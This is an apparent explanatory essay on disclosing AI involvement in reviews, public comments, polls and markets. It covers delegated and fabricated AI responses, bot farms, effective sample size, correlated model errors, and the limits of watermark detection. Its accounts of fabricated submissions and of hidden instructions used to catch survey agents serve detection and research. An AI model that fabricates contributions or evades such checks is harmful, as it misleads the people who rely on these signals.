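# Disclosing which AI systems contributed to a public signal or decision

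## What there is to disclose about AI in reviews, comments, polls and markets

Suppose an online shop gives a kettle 4.6 stars from 1,000 reviews. A shopper who relies on that figure assumes that the reviews come from roughly 1,000 different people, that most of them bought and used the kettle, and that each formed an opinion without consulting the others. Amazon wrote that its reviews caught on because customers wanted to hear from people who had spent their own money on the product and used it. In a single year, 125 million customers left nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings there. No shopper reads more than a handful, so shoppers have to rely on the total.

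Language models now write some reviews and comments, and AI agents (language models that can operate a browser or another program) can also log in, tick the boxes and press submit. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of submission that AI has made easy to produce, including product reviews and public comments on regulations. The people who publish the totals seldom say how much of the material came from AI, which systems produced it, or for whom.

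An *aggregated signal* is a total, average, ranking or price that combines many contributions and that readers take as the view of a group. Examples are the kettle's rating, the tally of comments for and against a proposed regulation, the percentages in an opinion poll, and the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. A *contribution* is one item that goes into the signal, such as a review, a survey response or an order to buy. The *collector* is the body that gathers contributions and publishes or uses the result, such as a shopping platform, a pollster, a government agency or an exchange. An AI system's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it contributes.

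*Provenance* is the recorded origin and history of a single contribution. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it similarly, as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing or delivering a thing. *Composition disclosure* is a statement of what share of the whole signal came from AI and, where the collector knows, from which systems and for which principals. A collector can hold detailed provenance for every item without publishing anything about composition. It can also estimate the AI share without being able to identify any particular AI contribution.

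Even an accurate count of AI reviews might not show how much they contributed to the kettle's 4.6-star rating. An Amazon employee confirmed in a seller-forum thread, *Rating not changing after 5 star*, that the company computes star ratings with machine-learned models rather than a simple average. Amazon does not count a star-only rating from a customer without a verified purchase until that customer adds text, an image or a video.

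### Five facts about one contribution

A disclosure about a single review or survey response could state any of five things:

1. whether AI was involved at all;
2. how much of the work it did;
3. which model it was;
4. who operated it;
5. whose view the contribution carries.

The company that supplies the model, the one that runs the agents and the one that pays for the posts can all be different. A hotel owner, for example, may pay a marketing agency to post praise, and the agency may run its agents on a third company's model. Knowing the model would not identify the agency or the hotel, and the hotel would still be unknown if the agency were named.

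How much of the work AI did is a matter of degree, which makes it hard to publish a single percentage. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes AI use by study participants as a continuum with no clear cutoffs, from help with a translation to an agent that completes the whole study. Suppose that of the kettle's 1,000 reviews, 300 had their grammar fixed by a model, 50 were written by a model from a customer's few notes, and 20 came from agents with no human customer. The "AI share" is then 37%, 7% or 2%, depending on where the collector draws the line. All three figures are accurate, so a composition disclosure needs to state its cutoff.

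The W3C model covers the other facts fairly well, although it predates language models. It treats software as a possible agent, whose provenance can include its vendor and version history. It can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The standard's example is a student who publishes a web page about an academic department. The fact that the department gave the instruction may matter a great deal, even if the student's identity does not. The same applies to much of what follows. For example, a reader of public comments probably cares less about which model wrote them than about who asked for them.

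Whose view a text expresses is the hardest of the five to determine. The sociologist Erving Goffman split the idea of a speaker into an animator, who physically produces the words; an author, who chooses them; and a principal, whose position they express. A politician reading a speechwriter's text is animator and principal but not author. In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) apply this scheme to academic papers and conclude that AI can take over much of the wording while a human remains the principal, because the human decides which AI-written material to use, edits it and stands behind the result. This reasoning works for a scholar who reads the draft, but it is much less clear that it works for someone who never looks at what an agent submitted in their name.

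### Four kinds of AI contribution

The simplest case is the *polished* contribution, in which a person uses AI to express a view they already hold. For example, a buyer with limited English writes three rough sentences about the kettle's lid and has a model tidy them up. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) uses the term "revision" for the survey version, in which a model rewrites a respondent's answer for style but keeps its meaning, opinions and concrete details.

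In a *delegated* contribution, a real person lets an agent answer for them. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* gives the example of a store manager in Miami who opens a survey that pays $2.50 after a long shift. He clicks through a few questions, reaches one that asks for a written answer, and tells his browser's agent to do the rest. He accepted the invitation and collects the payment, but most of the answers are not his in any ordinary sense.

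*Fabricated* contributions come from one principal who runs many agents under invented or borrowed names. The same essay describes a bot farm with a hundred survey accounts. A real person takes the survey once while software records her pauses and clicks, and the system then replays slightly altered copies through the other accounts. If the names belong to real people, their consent also matters. A notice to commenters on US federal regulations, archived as ToS;DR's *User Notice*, asks people to submit only their own comments or those they have the commenter's permission to submit, and warns that knowingly false statements about one's identity or authority break federal law.

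*Simulated* respondents are openly artificial, at least at the start. A researcher asks a model to answer as a person of a certain age, income and region would, and reports the output as a simulation. According to the Insights Association's *Synthetic Participants in Market Research*, the model usually starts from real material, such as interview transcripts or survey results, and infers answers to new questions. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the professional body for US pollsters. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves the word "participant" for human beings and requires researchers to identify AI-created cases as such.

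The label "AI-generated" fits all four of these, loosely in the case of the polished review and exactly in the rest. All four could also come from the same model. The differences lie elsewhere:

| Kind | Work done by AI | Operator | Whose view it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | Wording | The contributor | The contributor's |
| Delegated | Most or all of the answer | The contributor | Uncertain: the contributor's, or a model's guess at it |
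| Fabricated | Everything | One principal behind many names | Nobody's, or the principal's many times over |
| Simulated | Everything | The researcher | Nobody's: a model's estimate of a group |

A shopper who discounts every review labelled "AI-generated" will dismiss honest buyers who used AI because their English is poor, while bot farms have no reason to label their reviews. The label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* favours labelling agents' actions, because people could mistake automated likes and shares for human opinion, but concedes that marking everything "synthetic" may convey little once AI produces most online content.

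Estimates of how common the problem is suffer from the same confusion. Reported use of language models approaches one third in crowd work that involves a lot of writing, according to the journal article *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found very little evidence of AI agents on nearly all the survey platforms it tested. The exception was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, at 16%. These results need not conflict, because the reported-use figure counts anyone who says they used a model for something, which includes a lot of polishing, while the survey study looked for responses that a chatbot completed.

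Some cases are hard to place in just one of the four kinds. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reported that many AI-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from individuals who wanted enough posts to earn the site's "Elite" badge. These reviews resemble delegation because real account holders are acting for themselves, but a reviewer who never visited the restaurant had no opinion to delegate.

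### Delegated opinion

Collectors have no settled view of whether delegation is fraud. *Who Answered This Survey?* argues that pollsters treat the Miami manager and the bot farm the same way when the two call for different responses. Survey researchers have long known that bored respondents "satisfice", or do the least they can to get through. A decade ago they ticked the same column all the way down, which was easy to spot, but now they can have an AI write a fluent paragraph with as little effort. The essay recommends making honest answers easier to give, for instance by accepting two or three words or a short voice reply, and considers it mostly a mistake to throw out suspected delegators.

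It claims more broadly that delegation will become normal. Respondents may come to prefer, or even demand, that an agent handle repeat questions and those whose answers it can predict well. Researchers are already building agents for a similar purpose. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes work with participants on agents to represent their preferences. The researcher planned to compare each agent's survey answers with the person's own, and to let the agents take part in a simulated local market for surplus solar power.

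One argument for counting an answer from such an agent as the person's opinion is that the agent starts from an actual individual's past answers and conversations, whereas a simulated respondent starts from a demographic profile. People also already let lawyers, brokers and trade unions speak for them. But nobody has yet shown that an agent reliably mirrors a particular person or preserves the variation between people, as the essay admits. The essay still predicts that the line between delegated and authentic answers will blur until the distinction stops being useful. That seems premature, because if a thousand people delegate to the same model and it fills the gaps in their data in the same way, the total will hold fewer than a thousand separate judgements, even if everyone delegated willingly. For a disclosure, it probably matters more whether the person supplied the view or checked it,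 and a collector can at least ask about that.

### What each signal leaves behind

What a collector can establish about AI involvement depends on the trace a contribution leaves, which differs a lot between reviews, comments, polls and markets.

Someone can examine a written review for a *watermark* (a hidden statistical mark that a model's developer puts into its output) or for an AI-like style. But since 2019 Amazon has let buyers leave a star rating with no text, which leaves only the account to examine. Amazon's *Behind the scenes* lists review history, sign-in activity and ties to other accounts among the data its models analyse. It also explains that a "Verified Purchase" badge means the reviewer bought the item on Amazon at a price open to most shoppers. The badge doesn't show who wrote the review. Outsiders see the text and the badge but not the account data, so anyone checking the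 kettle's reviews independently has much less evidence than Amazon does.

Public comments contain plenty of text but little information about who submitted them. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the US workplace safety regulator, describes the form on Regulations.gov, the federal comment portal. Commenters type or attach their comment, give an e-mail address, and state whether they are writing as an individual, for an organisation or anonymously. They also pass a reCAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated submissions. A person who pastes in a chatbot's letter and ticks the box by hand rightly passes, because the test concerns who is submitting the letter, not who wrote it.

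Online surveys mostly collect ticked boxes, plus a few written answers that are generally too short for style detectors. In one of the surveys that Wang and colleagues used, a typical human respondent's shortest answer was two words long. Surveys also produce session data, such as timing, mouse movements and attempts to paste text. Different checks don't always flag the same respondents. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text that only software would normally read, and 16 participants followed it. Only two of the 16 had a suspicious score from the bot-detection service running in the same survey.

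An order in a financial or prediction market contains no prose, so methods that detect AI from text don't work on it. It records what the trader wants to buy or sell, the price, the quantity, the time, and an account or member firm. Tags on orders and patterns of trading can reveal AI involvement, but the public usually sees only prices and volumes. Readers also bring different assumptions to markets, because automated trading is ordinary in many of them and few people think a share price reflects only human decisions.

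### Two kinds of error

Any test for AI contributions will miss some of them and wrongly flag some human contributions. Its *sensitivity* is the share of AI contributions it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of human contributions it flags. Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a contribution. Lowering the threshold catches more AI contributions but also wrongly flags more human ones.

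Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off for agents that imitated real respondents across whole surveys. At a threshold that flags 5% of humans, the best existing text detectors caught 12.0% of the agents on average, and the researchers' own method, which looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, caught 27.7%. In a survey of 1,000 respondents, 100 of them agents, the researchers' method would flag about 28 agents and 45 humans, so most of the respondents flagged would be human. At a stricter threshold that flags 1% of humans, it would flag only nine humans but catch just 15 or 16 of the agents.

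False positives can also inflate estimates of how many survey participants are AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. But 2.4% of people tested in person, who were certainly human, also failed. If humans online fail at the same rate, misclassified humans account for a little over two of the six percentage points on the platform with the lowest failure rate.

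## How AI contributors change what a total, an average or a price means

AI contributions can shift an aggregated signal towards whatever the AI systems favour. They can also make the signal appear to rest on more separate judgements than it does. This second problem is harder to spot because it can happen without anyone pushing for a particular answer.

### Shifted totals

Suppose a poll asks whether people support a proposal. People support it at a rate *h*. AI systems supply a share *a* of the responses and support it at a rate *m*. Then:

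observed support = (1 − *a*)*h* + *am*

If 52% of people support a proposal, but 5% of poll responses come from AI and all of those oppose it, the poll shows only 49.4% support (0.95 × 52%), which turns a majority into a minority. A small number of fake responses can reverse a close poll. If 1,000 people split 520 to 480 in favor, adding 41 "no" answers produces a majority against.

The poll is off by *a*(*m* − *h*), the AI share times the gap between AI and human support. Even a large AI share doesn't distort the total if the AI answers match people's. The same formula works for averages, with mean scores in place of rates. The kettle with 4.6 stars is an example, assuming for simplicity that the shop uses a plain average and that 5% of the reviews come from AI. If those reviews all gave five stars, the human average is 4.58, so they barely changed the rating. If they were one-star reviews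 from a competitor's agents, the human average is 4.79.

A pollster who announces only that 5% of responses came from AI therefore hasn't given readers enough information to correct the result. If the poll shows 49.4% in favour, support among the human respondents could be anywhere from 46.7% (if every AI response was in favour) to 52% (if every one was against). Publishing the result with and without the suspected AI responses would fix this, as far as the pollster can identify them.

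The effect also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared survey answers from 37 models with those of a human sample. On average, the models agreed with statements 0.24 standard deviations more than people did, but Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 0.54 less than people and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite agreed 1.26 more. If one model supplied 40% of a survey's responses, Claude Sonnet 5 would lower the average agreement by about 0.2 standard deviations, and Nova 2 Lite would raise it by about 0.5. The models also tended to avoid the ends of the scale, so AI responses could reduce the share of "strongly agree" answers without changing the average much.

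### Lost independence

Averaging many answers works because individual errors partly cancel. Errors that contributors share don't cancel, however many contributors there are.

*Effective sample size* is the number of independent contributions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones actually received. Suppose *n* contributions have the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, whereas *k* independent contributions would have an average with variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives:

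effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to panels of language models. The result is *n* when *r* = 0 and 1 when *r* = 1. For values of *r* in between, it levels off at 1/*r* as *n* grows. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, any number of contributions is worth at most two independent ones.

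Now take a survey with 1,000 responses, 600 from independent people and 400 from copies of one model. Any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, and all responses have the same variance, which we can set to 1. The people contribute 600 to the variance of the sum, and the copies contribute 400 × (1 + 399 × 0.5) = 80,200. Dividing 1,000² by the total, 80,800, gives an effective sample size of about 12. Some variations:

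| Responses averaged | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 600 people, 400 copies of one model | 12 |
| 600 people, 100 copies each of four mutually independent models | 48 |
| 600 people, 40 copies of one model | 288 |
| 600 people | 600 |

A pollster's usual formula would give 1,000 responses a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the margin for 12 independent answers is about 28 points.

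By the formula, the 400 copies carry about as much information as two people, but a simple average gives them 40% of the weight. If the model isn't biased, a collector that could identify the copies and count them as two people would have an effective sample of 602. In a poll, it would make more sense to drop the copies and keep the other 600 responses.

The third row of the table shows what happens if a filter catches 90% of the copies. The 40 that remain still reduce the information available from the human answers by more than half, whereas wrongly discarding 5% of the people would lose only 30 answers. This arithmetic favors aggressive filtering, but the people a filter discards may not be typical. If it tends to flag those who write in a second language, for example, discarding them shifts the total again.

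The statement "40% of responses came from AI" is true of both signals in the first two rows of the table, although one contains four times as much information as the other. This is the main reason to name the AI systems as well as count their responses. Names matter less if the collector can identify and remove every AI response than if it knows only the overall share or has good reason to keep AI contributions, as a market might.

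Agents' answers can also be correlated because the agents share a principal. If one company instructs 400 agents to oppose a rule, they will all give the same answer, whichever models they run on. But answers from agents that share a model can be close to independent if 400 people each give an agent their own settled view to submit. Similarly, a review that an AI has only polished is as independent as the reviewer's own opinion.

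The example treats the 600 people as fully independent. That assumption is reasonable for a random-sample poll, which measures what people think, so a mistaken belief that many of them share is part of the result. The assumption is less reasonable for a forecast, where people can all be wrong in the same way. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.1, 600 people would be about as informative as 10 independent forecasters.

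### How alike different models are

The correlation of 0.5 was an assumption. Most evidence about real models comes from tests with known answers, where researchers can check whether models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. For the multiple-choice questions, it measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The rate was 60% in the 71-model dataset, where picking wrong options at random would give one third, and 42% in the 349-model dataset, where it would give about 13%. Random picking is an undemanding baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from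 the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

Naming the AI systems that contributed does not always reveal how alike their judgements are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A disclosure naming both products would have suggested two sources of judgement when there was practically one.

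Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected their measure of similarity for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, CAPA, takes the observed agreement between two models' answer probabilities, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the difference by the largest value it could take. A score of zero means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. On both benchmarks, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation.

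Neither study's headline figure can be used directly in the effective sample size formula, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports correlations for more recent models. The models chose the better of two responses in 400 cases with a trusted answer. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Across all the leading models tested, pairs from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's Gemini models.

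If the correlation between the four models in the worked example is 0.42, the effective sample size falls from 48 to about 14, which is hardly better than 400 copies of a single model would give. So when all the models are at the frontier, readers may learn little about independence from a list of company names. Errors are less correlated in a mix of strong and weak models, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones.

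Copies of one model can be much more alike than the example assumes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small open-weight models for rough numerical estimates and collected 2.51 million answers. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. Thirty copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. At a correlation of 0.9, the survey with 400 copies would have an effective sample size of seven.

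Their analysis also explains why more copies barely help. Each answer's error combines the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, with random scatter. Averaging removes only the scatter. Averaging thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, when unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Making the models' output more random changed the team's error by about 1% at most. The shared error also connects the two kinds of damage. On any one question, it shifts the total. The effective sample size reflects how large such shifts tend to be when nobody knows their direction in advance.

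All these studies score models against a correct answer, which a poll doesn't have. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) comes closer to polling. It compares the spread of 32 models' answers with the spread of human answers on three sets of language questions on which people disagree. Together, the models came about as close to the human distribution as two to four randomly chosen people would. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised the figure to four at most.

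Laboratory tests may overstate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models write strikingly similar open-ended text. They argue that much of the similarity, though not all of it, comes from answering the same prompt, and that changing the prompts makes responses more varied. Agents in the real world would have different instructions and users.

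But detailed personas don't seem to restore human variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the attributes of a real participant in the European Social Survey. Across 15 attitude questions, the real participants' answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, and the synthetic respondents' answers varied along about five.

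Pairwise correlations can also make joint failures look rarer than they are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that the 67 models tested were all wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, roughly two and a half times what a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted. That estimate rests on only 17 problems. Knowing which models are unalike does help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that majority votes by groups of five dissimilar models, chosen from 38, gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

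### Signals read for reasons and signals read as counts

AI contributions can still be useful. Suppose an AI system writes a public comment claiming that a proposed limit on a chemical contradicts the agency's own measurements. The claim is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and an official can check it. A thousand copies of the comment would waste the official's time without making the argument any stronger or weaker.

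AI contributions can also add information to forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. The best combination of five forecasts they found used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but leaving it out hurt the combined forecast most because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The paper also cites earlier work in which the combined forecast of 12 models matched that of about 900 people.

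This defence works when people read a signal for its reasons, such as the arguments in a set of public comments, but not when they read it as a count, such as a poll percentage or a tally of comments for and against. An item matters in a count because it represents a person, so even a well-argued fake inflates the count.

In surveys meant to measure what people know, a correct answer from AI is worse than a wrong one from a human. Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, notes that health surveys are based on the assumption that answers reflect what respondents themselves know, believe or have experienced. If a survey asks whether antibiotics cure colds and respondents have a chatbot answer for them, the results will overstate how much the public knows. An agency that relies on those results might then cancel a campaign that people need.

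Product reviews combine a star rating, which is close to a count, with text that gives reasons. Many of those reasons are testimony. A shopper can't check the claim that a kettle's lid cracked after three weeks, and the claim is useful only if somebody owned the kettle. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently and at length but has never used it. So the defence covers only the parts of a review that a reader can verify, such as a comparison of published specifications.

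Market prices don't fit clearly into either group. Traders with more money can move a price further, so the mixture formula for polls doesn't apply. Someone who uses a prediction market only as a forecast should welcome AI traders if they make it more accurate. But people also trust a price more when many traders seem to agree on it. If most of those traders rely on the same model, a price that implies an 80% chance may reflect little more than that model's estimate.

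Spiro found a mean correlation of 0.77 among three older models' forecasting errors on 568 resolved questions. This probably overstates how alike their judgement was. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (one or zero), so even two excellent forecasters would both have large errors in the same direction when an unlikely event happened.

Forecasters who consult the same chatbot could also lose independence, even if no AI system takes part. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After allowing for everyone's movement towards the truth, Spiro detected no pull of human forecasts towards the models' answers. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it doesn't rule one out. Labelling AI trades wouldn't reveal any such effect,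 because the people who asked the chatbot would place the trades themselves.

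## Watermarks and signed records

A collector can name the AI systems behind its reviews or comments only if it has evidence of where the text came from. The company that runs a model can supply that evidence by hiding a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words or by attaching a signed record to the files the model produces. A collector can also plant its own mark in the material it sends to contributors.

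### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token at random using those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a watermark that adjusts the scores:

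1. A hash function (a fixed formula, which can include a secret key) turns the preceding token into a number.
2. That number seeds a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" part, containing a share *g* of all tokens, and a "red" part.
3. The software adds a constant to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual, and the process starts again with a new division.

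Readers don't notice the watermark because the green tokens change at every step. "Lid" might be green after "the" and red after "loose". When one token is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus for green tokens is too small to change which token is chosen. The watermark therefore builds up where several words would work equally well.

A detector with the key can recompute every division and count the green tokens, and it doesn't need the model to do so. Someone who writes without knowing the divisions will use green tokens at about the rate *g*, by chance. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is:

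z = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which would happen to about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

Suppose *g* is 0.25 and the watermark raises the green share to 45%. A marked text of 100 tokens then has 45 green tokens where chance would give 25, so z = 20/√18.75, or about 4.6, which passes the threshold. A 20-token review of the kettle (roughly 15 words) with the same watermark has nine green tokens where chance would give five, so z = 4/√3.75, or about 2.1, which does not pass.

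Those are typical values, and individual texts vary around them. If we treat each token as an independent draw, we can also work out how many marked texts would pass:

| Tokens | Green by chance | Green in a typical marked text | z | Marked texts with z above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 9 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 40 | 10 | 18 | 2.9 | 21% |
| 100 | 25 | 45 | 4.6 | 69% |
| 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 | 99% |

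So a strict threshold doesn't work for short reviews. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch 59% of the marked 20-token reviews, but it would also flag 4% of the human ones. If all 1,000 of the kettle's reviews were this short and 50 were marked, the detector would flag about 29 of the marked reviews along with 39 written by people.

A stronger mark would be easier to detect in short text. One example in the 2023 paper has only 36 tokens, but 28 of them are green, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. However, a stronger mark also pushes the model further from the words it would otherwise have chosen.

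### SynthID-Text and its detection rates

Companies now mostly use methods that avoid this drawback. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces these methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They change only the source of randomness, not the model's probabilities. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows that pi was used can later check the record of the game against its digits.

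Google DeepMind published the best-known version, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each token through a small tournament. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, and each candidate gets a 0 or a 1 for every round, computed from the secret keys and the preceding tokens. Candidates are compared in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. The detector recomputes these values for the finished text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Nature Asia's summary of the paper describes a "distorting" mode, which trades some quality for a stronger mark, and a "non-distorting" mode. Results from about 20 million live responses by Google's Gemini suggested that the non-distorting mode did not reduce quality.

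In independent tests, SynthID-Text was fairly weak on passages as long as a detailed review. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran its public code in non-distorting mode on two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). At a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages. It did little better than guessing on computer code. The tests used a simple detector, and a company may use a better detector or a stronger watermark.

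OpenAI reports better results for its own method, textGrain. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, also with a target of 1% false positives. It did much worse on mathematics, where wording can vary less. The two sets of figures come from different models and texts, so they don't show which method is better.

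Two hundred tokens is around 150 words, which is long for a product review and very long for a survey answer. The EU's marking rules exempt "very short text", according to Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

A collector that wants to describe the whole signal, rather than judge each review, could get around the length problem by pooling the reviews. If 100 of 1,000 reviews carry the mark from the earlier example, and each review is 20 tokens long, the expected number of green tokens is 5,400 out of 20,000. Chance alone would produce about 5,000, so z is about 6.5. The collector would then have strong evidence that some of the text was marked, but would not know which reviews contained it. Reviewers reuse phrases such as "highly recommend", and the same pair of words always gets the same colour, so repetition could distort the score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues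 handle repetition within a text by counting each repeated sequence once, and a pooled test would have to do the same across all the reviews. It would also need the underlying scores, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that companies' detection interfaces compute a score and return only a verdict.

### Who marks text and who can check it

Three of the largest AI companies have deployed text watermarks or begun to, and they differ over where the mark applies:

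| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | The method is public, but no public tool tests the deployed mark |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide and with no opt-out | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; elsewhere only where a customer of its programming interface (API) switches marking on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

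Anthropic began with the models it launched after 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking duty took effect, and has since extended marking to many older ones. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes certain settings for how randomly the model picks words. OpenAI started later and more cautiously. In October 2026, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI's textGrain method combines the green-list idea with one that preserves the model's probabilities, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) concludes that this combination makes the mark harder to detect.

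The collectors that most need a detector may not be able to get one. Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations include regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, so an agency sorting public comments might qualify. Shopping platforms and pollsters aren't among the examples. Businesses can get access to check their own Claude output, but that wouldn't help a shop check its customers' reviews.

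Even a collector with access to every detector would have to run them all, because each company uses its own keys, and the errors would add up. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, independently of one another, about 49 of every 1,000 such reviews would be flagged at least once. A shared detection service could manage the combined error rate, but Nemecek and colleagues found that none exists.

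Outsiders can't easily detect a watermark without the key, even with unlimited access to the model. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried a published test that has a model complete sentences and checks whether its word preferences shift with the preceding tokens. The test found no such shift in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned version did find one. The share of answers using the model's most common word varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit of a preceding number, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that were unmarked at the time.

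That result looks like a watermark but was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others. An unmarked open-weight model also varied by about as much. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two comparison models, as marked. Its variation on identical prompts rose from 12 to 47 points. The other, Haiku 4.5, showed no clear change, although Anthropic listed it too. A platform holding one finished review has far less text to test than this audit, which collected thousands of responses per model.

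### What a detected mark establishes

A detected watermark indicates that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words. It establishes the first of the five facts set out earlier (AI involvement), much of the third (which model) and a little of the second (how much of the work AI did). It doesn't identify the operator or show whose view the text expresses.

The watermark attaches to words, not opinions, so some polished reviews carry a detectable mark and others may not. When a buyer writes a kettle review in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so according to Anthropic the translation carries a watermark, just as a fabricated review would. If the buyer instead writes in English and asks only for corrected grammar, most of the words are still the buyer's own, and the review may have no detectable mark.

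A watermark could also identify the operator. Nemecek and colleagues describe "multi-bit" watermarks, which carry a short message such as an account identifier. A company could get a similar result by giving each customer a different key and checking which one matches. Either method would help a collector find 400 agents working for one client, but it would also let the AI company trace its customers' writing. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information. Outsiders can't confirm this because they can't tell whether customers share a key or have separate ones.

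### Signed records

Unlike a watermark, a signed record is stored alongside the content and leaves it unchanged. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. When a program makes or edits a file, it records what it did in the file's metadata (information stored with a file but not displayed as part of it) and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether someone has since altered the signed material.

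A valid signature on one of these records is nearly certain evidence of who issued it, so unlike with watermarks, there is no threshold to choose and length doesn't matter. Anyone can also check the records with Anthropic's free tool for files or other software that follows the standard, whereas Anthropic's text detector remains restricted.

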